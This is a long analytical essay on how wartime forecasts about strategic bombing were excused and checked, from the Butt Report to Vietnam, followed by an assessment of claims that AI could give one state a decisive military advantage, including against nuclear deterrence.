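By the end of the war, bombing had left 7.5 million Germans homeless, about a third of the number Cherwell had expected. The Allies had dropped far more than the 400,000 tons he had allowed for, although they aimed much of it at oil plants, railways and other targets. The bombing was a catastrophe for the people who lived through it, as Cherwell had predicted, but the German government went on fighting.

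### A judge's report and Harris's reply

In April 1942 the government asked John Singleton, a High Court judge, what Britain could expect from bombing Germany at full strength for six, twelve and eighteen months. Singleton reported on 20 May. He could not decide how much the Blitz had harmed British production or morale, so he had no measure to apply to Germany. *The Offensive at Risk* notes that he also thought it impossible to predict how accurate bombing might become in eighteen months. He did not believe bombing could win the war by itself, but he doubted whether Germany would withstand twelve or eighteen months of continuous and increasing bombing if Russia could hold it on land.

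The head of the navy cited the report as a reason to move aircraft to the war at sea, and Portal answered that it proved nothing because it reached no conclusions. But Singleton had given a condition and a time limit of eighteen months, which made his forecast easier to check than most. The Russians did hold and the bombing increased, yet Germany fought on for almost another eighteen months after the limit passed in November 1943.

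Harris wanted a large-scale test of bombing instead of more inquiries. On 30 May 1942, three months after taking over Bomber Command, he sent about a thousand aircraft to Cologne in one night, a number he reached by using crews still in training. The raid heavily damaged about a third of the city. In June he told Churchill that air power could knock Germany out of the war "in a matter of months" if Britain used it properly, which meant bringing back the bombers that were hunting submarines or serving in the Middle East. By his count, Bomber Command had only 11 per cent of Britain's front-line military aircraft, and half of its effort went to naval and military targets. In a newsreel that year, he told people who thought bombing could never win a war that it had never been tried yet.

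Harris's remark was true, and it was a fair reply to anyone who claimed to know that bombing would fail. But an untried method may not work, and his conditions made a complete trial unlikely. Britain could not ignore the submarines sinking the ships that carried its food and fuel, so some aircraft would always be doing other work, and Harris could always blame a disappointing result on that diversion. Churchill declined to "adopt or endorse" Harris's view. Churchill ranked the bombing second to the largest land operations and continued to expand the force.

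### Political restraint in Korea and Vietnam

After 1945 American airmen also blamed disappointing results on politicians, who they said had held them back. General Curtis LeMay, who ran Strategic Air Command in the 1950s, said of the Korean War that "we never did hit a strategic target". But Trimble points out that American bombers had destroyed most of North Korea's industry in 1950. LeMay's complaint makes more sense if the targets that mattered were in China, where the American government would not let him bomb.

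The argument is stronger for Vietnam. From 1965 to 1968 President Lyndon Johnson increased the bombing of North Vietnam in steps and put many targets near Hanoi and the port of Haiphong off limits. In December 1972 President Richard Nixon sent B-52 bombers against both cities for eleven days, and the two sides signed a peace agreement the following month. Many airmen concluded that the same campaign in 1965 would have won the war quickly. Trimble thinks North Vietnamese accounts partly support them, because they indicate that the B-52 raids frightened the population and pressured the leaders negotiating in Paris. Meilinger lists the claim that strategic bombing failed in Vietnam as a myth about air power.

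Mark Clodfelter, who was an air force officer, replies in *The Limits of Air Power* that the comparison leaves out what had changed between 1965 and 1972. In 1965 most enemy troops in the south were guerrillas who needed few supplies from the north, but in 1972 North Vietnam was fighting with tanks and artillery, which needed large amounts of fuel and ammunition. Johnson wanted to preserve an independent South Vietnam, while Nixon mainly wanted terms on which the United States could leave. Nixon had also opened relations with China, so he ran less risk of a wider war. Avoiding that wider war had been one of Johnson's main aims, and unlimited bombing might have started it. If bombing could win only at a serious risk of fighting China, it was not decisive in the war Johnson was trying to fight.

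*The Foundations of US Air Doctrine* (Watts, 1984) explains why American airmen so often met conditions they had not allowed for. Watts, an Air Force officer who had flown 100 missions over North Vietnam, argues that the main assumptions of American air doctrine had hardly changed since the Air Corps Tactical School taught them in the 1930s. Airmen treated war as "a vast engineering project" whose details they could calculate like the load on a dam. They left out what the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz called friction: danger, exhaustion, chance, poor information and an enemy who does the unexpected. General Haywood Hansell, who had helped write the American plan for bombing Germany, read a draft and strongly disagreed.

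Every doctrine has to simplify, so leaving things out is not always a mistake. But if Watts is right, cloud over the target, wrong intelligence and cautious governments are all normal in war. A planner who leaves them out of a forecast should expect the forecast to be too optimistic, and should not treat each one as bad luck when it appears. Trimble finds that the Air Force made this mistake after Korea, when it treated the political limits on bombing as an exception and prepared for a war without them.

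### What an excuse does to a belief

A theory of bombing makes predictions only when combined with auxiliary assumptions, such as that there are enough bombers or that crews can find the target. When a prediction fails, either the theory or one of these assumptions may be wrong, so a believer can always blame an assumption.

Suppose an officer is 80 per cent sure that bombing can win the war. He thinks early results have a 20 per cent chance of being poor if he is right and a 90 per cent chance if he is wrong. The early results are poor. Before he saw them, the chance that he was right and the results would be poor was 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the chance that he was wrong and they would be poor was 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. He should now be about 47 per cent sure, because 0.16 ÷ (0.16 + 0.18) is about 0.47.

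Now suppose he decides that, with such bad navigation, even a sound theory would have given poor results nine times in ten. The probability of poor results if the theory is sound then rises from 0.2 to 0.9, and the same calculation puts the probability that the theory is sound at 0.72 ÷ (0.72 + 0.18) = 0.8.

| | Without the excuse | With the excuse |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of poor results if the theory is true | 0.2 | 0.9 |
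| Chance of poor results if it is false | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Likelihood ratio (first row divided by second) | 0.22 | 1 |
| Belief after poor results | 0.47 | 0.8 |

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. When the ratio is 1, the evidence gives no reason to change the belief, so an officer who fully accepts the excuse learns nothing from a year of failed raids about whether the theory is true.

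He will often be unsure whether the excuse is true. If he thinks it has a one in four chance of being true, the chance of poor results under a true theory is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.375, and his belief should fall to about 0.63. His belief should be closer to 0.8 only if he has separate evidence for the excuse. The Butt Report gave the RAF such evidence in 1941.

But the excuse no longer applies once crews can find their targets, and the officer must then go back to the 0.2. Another set of poor results should lower his confidence to 0.47, and a third, if it is independent of the second, to about 0.16. If he finds a new excuse each time, he can stay at 0.8 for the whole war.

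### When an excuse is legitimate

An excuse that blames a weapon's failure on a missing condition is legitimate if the people who offer it do two things. They must say how others can check for the condition without waiting to see whether the weapon succeeds. They must also say what result would count against the theory once the condition is met.

The excuse "better navigation aids will fix this" met the first requirement. In March 1942 Bomber Command began to use Gee, which let navigators work out their position from radio pulses sent by ground stations. On the night of 22 April, 69 aircraft set out to bomb Cologne using Gee alone. As *The Offensive at Risk* reports, some of their bombs fell ten miles away, and even Harris eventually admitted that crews could not aim by it. But Bomber Command's researchers estimated that Gee doubled the number of aircraft reaching the target area. The excuse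 was therefore partly right, and as later aids improved accuracy further, bad navigation explained less of what bombing failed to achieve.

A request for enough bombers to win is legitimate only if it includes a number, since otherwise only the enemy's surrender can prove that there were enough. The planners of September 1941 deserve credit for specifying 4,000 heavy bombers and 75,000 tons of bombs a month. Bomber Command never had that many heavy bombers, but in the second half of 1944 the British and Americans together dropped about 80,000 tons a month on Germany, and Germany was still fighting at the end of the year. Much of this tonnage went to oil plants and railways, so it was not an exact test of bombing towns, but the plan had needed only a quarter of the bombs to hit them.

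The claim that German morale was about to crack became impossible to check. In December 1940 the Ministry of Information reported that the Germans would not stand a quarter of the bombing that the British had endured. In 1943 alone Germany took about eight times the tonnage that London had taken in the Blitz and held out, so the ministry was wrong. Later versions were vaguer. Portal wrote in October 1941 that, according to informed opinion, German morale was much more vulnerable than British morale, and Sinclair told ministers the following March that German morale was low. Neither gave a date, a weight of bombs or a sign to look for, so a believer could suppose that the Germans were close to breaking however long they held out.

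Political restraint falls between these cases. Anyone can check whether a government limited the bombing, since the lists of forbidden targets exist. But airmen who blame the limits also need to say what bombing without those limits would have achieved, against which kind of enemy and for what aim. The 1972 campaign comes closest to a test, but too much else had changed by then for it to be conclusive.

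People who expect to rely on an excuse later should promise less beforehand. Sinclair and Portal listed four conditions for Cherwell's results but still called his calculation convincing. Portal had offered victory in six months on the single condition that he got the 4,000 bombers, without saying how likely Britain was to build them or how likely the Germans were to give in if it did.

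## What did wartime secrecy hide, and from whom?

The figures on what British bombers were achieving were secret, so Sinclair and Portal could call Cherwell's arithmetic convincing with little risk of public contradiction. Tizard and Blackett could challenge it because their posts gave them access to such figures. Most members of parliament, journalists and aircrew did not have that access, and before the summer of 1941 even the Air Staff had few useful figures.

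### Judging raids without cameras

After each raid, intelligence officers asked the crews where they had bombed and what they had seen. Most crews answered in good faith. A navigator who calculated that he was over Essen, and then saw fires and gunfire below, had some reason to trust his calculation but no way to find out if it was wrong.

The other evidence was little better. Webster and Frankland list news that leaked out of Germany, reports from British representatives in neutral countries and from neutral diplomats and businessmen in Germany, and secret intelligence. From early 1940 the Ministry of Economic Warfare, a civilian department that studied the German economy, turned this material into highly unreliable fortnightly surveys of bomb damage. The Air Ministry's intelligence staff drew even more optimistic conclusions from the same material, so the difference probably came from who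 was judging it. The public communiqués based on these estimates were often "entirely misleading".

Photographs taken by day after a raid could have corrected the estimates much sooner, but the Air Ministry was slow to use them because of neglect, not secrecy. It had begun the war without suitable cameras or aircraft, and its staff could not interpret pictures taken from a great height. A civilian firm, the Aircraft Operating Company, owned a machine that could measure such pictures accurately, but for some time the ministry did not accept its offers of help. The ministry took over the firm only after Churchill, then in charge of the navy, wrote that the Admiralty would do so if the ministry did not.

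On 10 April 1940, before the night offensive began, Bomber Command concluded that the average crew "could not be relied upon to identify and attack targets at night" except in the best visibility (quoted in Wakelam, *Bomber Harris and Precision Bombing*, 2011). For more than a year afterwards, it still relied mainly on crews' own reports of whether they had found the target.

### Who read the Butt Report

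The Butt Report circulated quickly among a small number of people. It went to Bomber Command on 18 August 1941, and Saundby wrote down his objections three days later. On 2 September Cherwell told Churchill that the figures, however inaccurate, showed the "supreme importance" of better navigation. Churchill sent the report to Portal as "a very serious paper" and asked what he proposed to do. On 8 September Air Vice-Marshal Carr, who commanded one of the bomber groups, argued that the lack of a photograph of the target did not prove that a crew had missed it. His objection was fair for any one photograph but weak when applied to several hundred. Portal replied to Churchill on 11 September.

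Within 24 days, the report had reached the people who could change how the RAF bombed Germany, but Parliament and the newspapers did not see it.

### What Parliament and the public heard

The Air Ministry gave the public its own account of the offensive in *Bomber Command*, a popular booklet covering the war up to July 1941, the last month that Butt studied. It quoted airmen's remarks, including a pun on the names of two German battleships that the RAF had been bombing in French ports: "The Scharnhorst doesn't look so Gneisenau". A sequel, *Bomber Command Continues*, covered "the rising offensive" up to June 1942.

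Parliament learned little more. On 20 January 1942 a member asked whether the RAF would step up its bombing of Germany. According to Hansard, the official record of Parliament, junior air minister Harold Balfour replied that the policy was still "to strike Germany as hard and as often as we can", subject to the weather and other needs. Bomber Command had been under orders since November to conserve its strength. Balfour could hardly have said so, because the Germans would then have known to expect a quiet winter.

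Five weeks later A. V. Hill, a Nobel Prize-winning physiologist and MP for Cambridge University, attacked the bombing policy in the House of Commons. According to Hansard for 24 February 1942, he called the Air Ministry's reports "far too optimistic". He thought the country had perhaps first realised this earlier that month, when the Scharnhorst, the Gneisenau and a third warship sailed home up the Channel after the RAF had dropped 4,000 tons of bombs near them. (The attacks had damaged the first two ships and helped to keep them in port for most of a year.) Hill said that most British bombs "hit nothing of importance". He wanted the large, long-range aircraft moved to the war at sea, and a combined staff from all three services, rather than the Air Staff "with their historic prejudices", to decide how much bombing to do.

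Hill was largely right about the bombing of 1941. He cited aerial reconnaissance and neutral observers but gave no figures for accuracy, so ministers had none to answer. He went too far, however, when he called it an illusion that bombing could substantially damage a well-defended enemy, since the bombing of Hamburg did so in 1943. On 4 March 1942 Sinclair told the Commons that the offensive would resume on the largest possible scale as soon as possible, according to the Press Association's *R.A.F. Bombing Policy*.

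Ten days before Hill spoke, the Air Staff made civilian morale the main target of the bombing without announcing it, though attentive readers could still guess. After the raid on Lübeck in March, newspapers published a photograph of the damage. A reader's letter in The Spectator, *Bombing Policy* (1942), pointed out that the bombers seemed to have aimed at the centre of the old town, although Churchill had said that Britain would not bomb civilians indiscriminately. Such pictures showed readers what a successful raid did to a town, but readers could not tell how many other raids had hit open country, because the photographs of those raids stayed secret.

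The rules were also looser for people who favoured bombing. In June 1942 Commander Bower, a member of parliament, asked whether commanders in the other services would be allowed to air their opinions in the press and on film, as Harris had. Clement Attlee, the deputy prime minister, answered that the publicity was connected with Harris's exceptional operations and that he saw no reason to limit ministers' discretion (Hansard, 18 June 1942). So Harris could make his case to cinema audiences, while officials who knew how often his crews missed could not reply in public.

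The British public wanted to know more. That summer the British press printed a speech addressed to the German people in Harris's name. The Observer, quoted in Airminded's *You have no chance*, thought British readers had studied it closely because they felt "a passionate need for some knowledge of our own strategy and policy".

### The scientists at Bomber Command

From September 1941, Bomber Command had its own scientists, the Operational Research Section under Basil Dickins, to check results. Britain shared this work with its main ally. When the US Eighth Air Force set up a similar group in October 1942, Dickins's section trained it, according to the Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963).

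Freeman Dyson, the future physicist, joined the section in July 1943 at 19. *A Failure of Intelligence* (Dyson, 2006) describes about thirty civilians and as many members of the Women's Auxiliary Air Force working in trailers behind the headquarters. One of his jobs was to find out whether a radar that warned crews of aircraft behind them saved lives. He could not simply compare the loss rates of bombers with and without it, because the bomber types that carried it most often also flew different missions from the others.

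Dyson therefore compared bombers of the same type on the same raid. Suppose 100 bombers of one type fly to Bremen, 60 of them carry the radar, and five fail to return. If the radar makes no difference, about three of the missing five should have been carrying it. For each type on each raid, he subtracted the expected number of missing bombers with radar from the actual number, then added up the differences. The total was no larger than chance would explain, so the radar was useless, and the crews who switched it off because of its false alarms had been right.

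Dyson then used the method to test whether experience helped crews survive. Bomber Command told its crews that their chances would improve after the first few operations, at a time when only about a quarter of them survived a full tour of thirty. Dyson found that experienced crews were lost as often as new ones. The command never accepted this finding, and he blames himself and his colleagues for not taking it seriously enough. It was a clue that something was killing crews who had no chance to react. German night fighters were flying underneath the bombers and firing upwards, and the section learned of this too late to help.

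Dyson and his superior, Reuben Smeed, also wanted to remove two gun turrets from each heavy bomber, because the gunners rarely saw the fighter that shot them down. They expected the lighter aircraft to fly 50 miles an hour faster and need a crew of five instead of seven. Even if just as many bombers had been lost, each would have carried two fewer men. The idea needed a trial, because gunners also served as lookouts and their guns may have kept some fighters at a distance. But according to Dyson, Dickins never pressed it on Harris. Dickins was a civil servant whose career depended on pleasing Harris, whereas Blackett, who advised the navy, was eminent enough to threaten to resign.

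Wakelam's account is very different. In July 1942 the section reviewed twelve attacks on Essen, and a senior operations officer agreed that the review had "proved conclusively the inefficacy of our present methods". Harris ordered his groups to study the review and brief crews from it before the next attack. Dickins later wrote that the command had always welcomed frank advice.

Both accounts may be accurate. Wakelam's best examples date from 1942 and early 1943 and concern how to find the target, which Harris badly wanted to know. Dyson's examples concern beliefs that helped keep up the crews' morale. He arrived later and wrote sixty years after the events, partly from memory. Neither account describes the section questioning the strategy. Its task was to get the most bombs on target for each aircraft lost, and a command can improve that figure every month without learning whether the bombs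 are winning the war. In a later interview, *Problems in bombing policy and aircraft design*, Dyson said the command needed somebody to tell it that "their basic strategy was wrong", and that nobody ever did.

The scientists were also cut off from the squadrons. Dyson recalls that the command disliked civilians collecting information there, so most of the scientists stayed at headquarters. During the attacks on Berlin in the winter of 1943–44, cloud prevented reconnaissance aircraft from photographing the results for weeks. In *Freeman Dyson on the Bombing of Civilians*, an extract from his 1979 memoir, Dyson recalls that crews meanwhile heard they were winning a battle that would help to decide the war. By his count, the command lost 492 bombers in the battle, and production in Berlin went on rising.

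### The Norden bombsight

In the United States, secrecy made the Norden bombsight famous. The engineer Carl Norden had designed it for the US Navy. The bombardier entered the aircraft's altitude and airspeed and data on how the bomb would fall, then kept a telescope's cross hairs on the target. From the movement needed to hold them there, the sight calculated the aircraft's speed over the ground and when to release the bombs. Armed guards carried the sight to and from the aircraft, and bombardiers swore an oath to protect it with their lives. Americans heard that it could drop a bomb into a pickle barrel from 20,000 feet.

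The guards and the oath made the claim about the Norden bombsight's accuracy easier to believe, but they were poor evidence for it, because an air force would guard an overrated sight as closely as an excellent one. Results from combat would have been better evidence, but the public could not see them. The Norden worked well in clear air over a practice range, but in Europe, with cloud, smoke and anti-aircraft fire, most American bombs missed by more than 1,000 feet.

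Secrecy kept the Norden bombsight from Britain more effectively than from Germany. Herman Lang, an inspector at the Norden factory, passed drawings of the sight to German intelligence in the late 1930s. When Britain asked for the sight in 1939, President Roosevelt refused.

### When the assessments came out

The public could check the wartime claims only when governments released the evidence, and in Britain that took decades.

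| Assessment | Written | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Butt Report | 1941 | 1961, in the appendices to Webster and Frankland |
| United States Strategic Bombing Survey, summary report on Europe | 1945 | 1945 |
| Harris's official despatch | 1945 | 1995 |
| British Bombing Survey Unit, overall report | Late 1940s | 1998 |

In 1951, Churchill's memoirs quoted his minute about the Butt Report. The official historians saw all the files but could not cite them exactly because the files were still closed. By then the RAF had built a new bomber force to carry nuclear weapons, so voters had paid for it before they could read the best study of how the first bomber force began.

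### How much does secrecy explain?

Much of the secrecy had good military reasons. When Bomber Command first dropped metal foil to confuse German radar, it lost 1.5 per cent of its aircraft instead of the usual 5, but within a month the Germans had adapted and losses were back to 5 per cent. Dyson's colleague Sebastian Pease helped plan a fake invasion fleet that drew German attention away from Normandy in June 1944, and did not tell even his friends in the section.

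Hiding the bombers' inaccuracy is harder to justify on these grounds, since the Germans could see where the bombs fell, though they could not always tell where the crews had aimed. Publishing Butt's figures would have shown the Germans how well darkness, haze and decoy fires protected the Ruhr, and discouraged the crews who had to go back there.

People's expectations and interests shaped their views on bombing more than their access to secret evidence did. Secrecy cannot explain why the belief lasted among those who saw the evidence. Portal and Cherwell knew Butt's figures and still argued, within months, that bombing could break Germany. Churchill also knew them and doubted that bombing would be decisive, but he let the programme grow because he had few other ways to attack Germany. Hill made his case in public without citing any secret figures.

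Secrecy reduced the number of people who had figures to support their objections. A minister could dismiss a critic who had none, and the RAF could usually judge its own results, with the optimism that Webster and Frankland found in its intelligence reports.

The Butt inquiry escaped this because it combined an outside investigator, raw data and access to the prime minister. Butt worked for the War Cabinet secretariat, so his career did not depend on the RAF. He used photographs and operational records rather than a summary by the people he was checking. Cherwell could get the results to Churchill in about two weeks. Dickins's section had the data but answered to Harris. Hill was independent but could not quote secret figures in the Commons. The Ministry of Economic Warfare was outside the RAF, but its evidence was poor and it was not represented where the final choices were made. Singleton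 was an outsider with the government's attention, but ministers had asked him for a forecast, which photographs could not settle.

Butt's access to Churchill depended on Cherwell, a strong supporter of bombing. When Cherwell produced his own calculation in March 1942, Tizard sent his corrections to Cherwell himself.

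## How is AI supposed to give one state a decisive advantage, and where could the argument fail?

Tizard could correct Cherwell's calculation because Cherwell had written down its assumptions. The expectation that AI will give one state a decisive strategic advantage also depends on a series of assumptions. Its supporters have published most of them, so outsiders can examine those too.

### The case for a decisive lead

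The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* (2014). He asked whether one project could get so far ahead that it could dominate the world, and thought the answer depended largely on how fast AI improves once it reaches about human level. If it then becomes superintelligent within days or weeks, the first project will probably finish before any rival begins the same transition, but if that takes decades, several projects will probably advance side by side.

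Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the idea to the United States and China in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and expected automated researchers to then make a decade of progress in AI algorithms in a year or less. A country only a few months ahead could then have AI far beyond human ability while its rival's AI was still roughly at human level. He compared a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991, and expected such a lead to be decisive "even against nuclear deterrents".

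Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang describe two levels of advantage in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its rivals in most contests, perhaps with a cyberweapon that wrecks their infrastructure, but their nuclear deterrents would still work. With a "strategic monopoly", it could defeat those deterrents too, so only this level would be decisive against a nuclear power. They compare the only state with superintelligence to the Spanish conquerors of the Aztecs, because it could speed up every kind of military research at once.

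Some people who run AI companies have made similar claims. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that democracies might turn their lead in AI into an "eternal 1991", meaning lasting dominance like that of the United States when the Soviet Union collapsed. In early 2025 he wrote that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Anthropic had earlier predicted, in a pitch to investors, that the companies with the best models of 2025 or 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up", but in late 2026 several companies were still within months of one another.

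*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) collects many of these statements under the name "dominance doctrine", where "doctrine" means only a set of beliefs. The paper contrasts it with an "extinction doctrine", which holds that people will lose control of superintelligence, and a "replacement doctrine", which holds that AI will take over much human work without overturning the balance between states. Andrea Miotti, a co-author, leads a group that campaigns against superintelligence, so the label comes from critics. But the paper quotes supporters directly, and most of the quotations are hedged with "could" or "might".

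The argument has six steps:

1. AI takes over most of the work of AI research, which then goes much faster.
2. A small lead over rivals grows instead of shrinking.
3. The leader's AI designs new weapons.
4. The leader builds and fields them before its rivals can copy or counter them.
5. The weapons defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent.
6. The leader keeps control of its AI throughout.

If each step were 80 per cent likely, given the ones before it, the chance that all six held would be 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent. Supporters would not accept equal odds for every step. They tend to see most of the uncertainty in the first two, and expect a state with superintelligence to manage the weapons without much trouble. International relations scholars who have criticised the argument mostly take AGI for granted and doubt the fourth and fifth steps.

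### What a six-month lead is worth

Suppose state B is six months behind state A in AI research when A's AI takes over A's research and makes it ten times faster. Over the next six months, A makes 0.5 × 10 = 5 years of ordinary progress. B, still working at the ordinary speed, only reaches the point where A started, so A's lead has grown from six months to five years.

B's AI then takes over, and B also speeds up tenfold. From then on the gap stays at five years of ordinary progress, and B reaches each of A's results six months after A does. The gap keeps growing only if research continues to accelerate. If A works at twenty times the ordinary speed while B works at ten, the gap widens by ten years of ordinary progress every year. But if A runs out of easy improvements after a year at tenfold speed and drops back to the ordinary speed, B needs only six more months to be half a year behind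 again, as it was at the start.

The calculation also assumes that AI speeds up every part of research. Experiments need chips, electricity and time, and faster thinking during a long training run does not make it finish sooner. If half of all research time is spent waiting for experiments, making the other half ten times faster speeds up research overall by a factor of 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 10), or about 1.8.

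| Share of research time that AI cannot shorten | Overall speed-up | What a six-month lead is worth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 times | 5 years |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 2.6 years |
| 25% | 3.1 times | 1.5 years |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 11 months |

Supporters reply that AI could shorten the waiting too. Amadori and colleagues report a suggestion that AI would design faster chips and help produce them. An AI that chose better experiments would also need fewer. Both are plausible, but new chips have to come from factories, which are slow to build.

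Besides following A, B can steal A's methods or the trained model itself, and it can try to stop A. Hendrycks and colleagues, who wrote one of the best-known accounts of an AI monopoly, predict that rivals would probably prevent one. They think sabotage, by cyberattack or by bombing data centres, is easy enough that no state could safely make an open bid for a strategic monopoly. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which each side could still retaliate after a nuclear first strike.

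Direct evidence supports part of the first step, because AI systems already write software for the people who build them. Researchers can measure how much of the remaining research these systems can do. The second step is an extrapolation. No laboratory has yet turned a lead in AI into one that its rivals could not close, and supporters of the argument would not expect one to do so until AI does most of the research.

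### From a design to a weapon in service

James Fearon, a political scientist, makes the case against a decisive advantage in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Sarah Kreps, Miles Brundage and others. He grants that AI might generate brilliant ideas for a drone swarm. But someone has to build the factories and production lines, then train units to use the drones. That takes thousands of small decisions by people with different interests and knowledge. Fearon therefore suspects that the greatest military gains will go to whichever state uses AI to make its defence industry far more efficient, and he thinks this depends more on government and society than on the AI.

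Suppose a weapon takes four years to design and four to build and bring into service. If AI makes the design work ten times faster, the total falls from eight years to 4.4. If state B is six months behind state A at each stage, it will field the same weapon six months after A. A would have a better one on the way by then, but that too would take years to build. So A must either win something decisive within those six months or use them to stop B.

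Supporters can answer this in two ways. First, Aschenbrenner expects robots to build the factories as well, which would shorten the building stage. Second, some weapons need almost no building. A cyberweapon, for example, is software that its owner can use on the day it is finished.

Alex Weisiger, another political scientist, agrees that AI would have its best chance of far outperforming people in cyberattack. But Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, points out that no cyberattack has yet disabled a whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia had every reason to try. He adds that AI would have no reliable way into a computer physically cut off from outside networks, a precaution known as an air gap. Attackers have crossed an air gap at least once, with the Stuxnet program, which was discovered in 2010 and damaged centrifuges in an Iranian nuclear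 plant.

Weisiger and Fearon both argue that intelligence has limits against an opponent who avoids being predictable. If a general privately tosses a coin to choose between two routes of attack, even a perfect intelligence can only guess the route until the order goes out. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy, and people use it in war and sport because it protects them against a cleverer opponent. Randomizing helps only when the opponent cannot guard both routes, and a state with very cheap drones might be able to guard both.

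Weisiger also doubts that speed would make AI decisive on the battlefield. Armies in Ukraine have soon countered each new use of drones, sometimes with something as simple as netting. Any system that gives one side a large advantage becomes the other side's main target, so an army that relied on AI would keep losing equipment and could advance only as fast as its factories replaced its losses. He expects the advantage to be large against a badly prepared army and much smaller against a modern one that lacks AGI.

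### Four competitions in future warfare

In a January 2026 RAND Corporation report, Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues examine how AI might change four contests found in most wars: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and attack against defence in cyberspace.

The report compares quantity and quality using the Lanchester square law, a model from the First World War in which every surviving unit can fire at any enemy unit. A force's strength is the quality of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* gives the report's example of 300 jets against 950 drones, in which each jet is nine times as lethal as a drone. The jets' strength is 9 × 300² = 810,000 and the drones' is 950² = 902,500, so the drones win, and on these figures about 300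 of them survive. The report also estimates that a crewed Chinese J-20 would cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter, so 950 robotic fighters would cost about as much as 200 J-20s.

A state that led in AI but built few aircraft could therefore lose to one that had adequate AI and large factories. This depends on how large the gap in quality can get. The analysts take their ratio of nine to one from a comparison of the German Me 262 jet and the American Mustang of 1945, and think it is about the most that either side can expect against a capable opponent. Someone who believes in superintelligence would reject that limit. If the gap were a hundred to one, the weaker side would need ten times as many aircraft as the stronger side, rather than three times as many.

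The report predicts that AI will help hiders as well as searchers. It describes "fog of war machines", AI systems that would direct decoys, send false radio traffic and move troops when no satellite was overhead. The searcher has to combine readings from many sensors into one picture. This problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method is guaranteed to solve every case quickly. Most of the cases that arise can still be easy, but a hider with AI can try to create the hardest ones on purpose.

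In the other two contests, the leader gains less than one might expect. Even if AI helped headquarters think better, commanders would still have to let local units decide how to reach their objectives, because those units know things that headquarters does not. In cyberspace, AI may eventually favour defenders by finding flaws in software before anyone uses it, although AI systems also give attackers a new target. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) quotes the report's recommendation that American forces invest in "mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience".

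These are judgements about future wars, based on models and past cases. They suggest that AI will be very useful in war and that an army without it may lose, but they give little support to the idea that getting the best AI first is enough to defeat a capable opponent.

### Could AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

Fearon uses North Korea to show how much nuclear weapons limit what a stronger state can do. North Korea's population is 7 per cent of America's and 2 per cent of China's, and its economy is tiny. Before 1945 such a country would have been almost helpless against a great power unless it was allied with another one, but its nuclear weapons now make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares older wars to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war.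 The weaker side can win the auction if it cares more about the outcome. Enormous wealth from AGI would therefore not let a state conquer a nuclear power, unless AGI also removed that power's ability to strike back.

In an interview recorded in November 2025, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, discussed three ways in which AI might do that. According to the transcript from 80,000 Hours, it could help an attacker to find and destroy every nuclear weapon at once, to disable the networks that carry the order to fire, or to shoot down whatever the enemy launched. They doubt that any of these would work reliably:

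| Route | How AI could help | What a defender could do |
|---|---|---|
| Find and destroy submarines | Combine sonar, magnetic and satellite data | Jam sensors; play recordings of submarines through decoys |
| Find and destroy truck-mounted missiles | Pick out launchers in satellite images | Hang nets over roads; build dummy launchers; drive faster |
| Disable command networks | Find flaws in software | Keep separate networks; give submarine captains sealed orders, as Britain does |
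| Shoot down missiles | Tell warheads from decoys; predict flight paths | Fire more decoys; deliver bombs by sea or smuggle them in |

Most of these countermeasures are simple, so a state would not need AI as good as its rival's to use them. There are also more drastic ones. Fearon mentions moving missile submarines into inland waters such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, out of reach of an enemy's navy. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, suggest that a desperate state could threaten to explode a hidden stockpile on its own territory and ruin the world's climate, which missile defence could not prevent. They also think more states might adopt "dead hand" systems, which launch automatically if the leadership is destroyed. Such measures might preserve deterrence, but they would make an accidental nuclear war more likely.

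An attacker would also have to trust an untested plan. Fearon points out that a disarming strike depends on thousands of uncertain steps all going right, and nobody can rehearse it against the real target. A simulation would rely on assumptions about an enemy who was trying to make them wrong. The air forces of the 1930s also struggled to predict the effects of bombing, but they could learn from failed raids and try again, whereas a failed nuclear first strike would probably bring immediate retaliation.

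### What a 95 per cent effective strike would leave

The summary of the 80,000 Hours (2026) interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* gives the example of a first strike that is 95 per cent effective. China had about 600 warheads in 2025, so about 30 would survive such a strike. Few leaders would accept even the possibility of 30 nuclear explosions on their own cities. Winter-Levy himself used 90 per cent when he made the point.

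A figure of 95 per cent could also mean the chance of destroying each target. Suppose a country has ten submarines at sea and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one. If those chances are independent, the chance of destroying all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of destroying all ten, the attacker would need a 99.5 per cent chance against each. Missing one could be disastrous, because a submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy.

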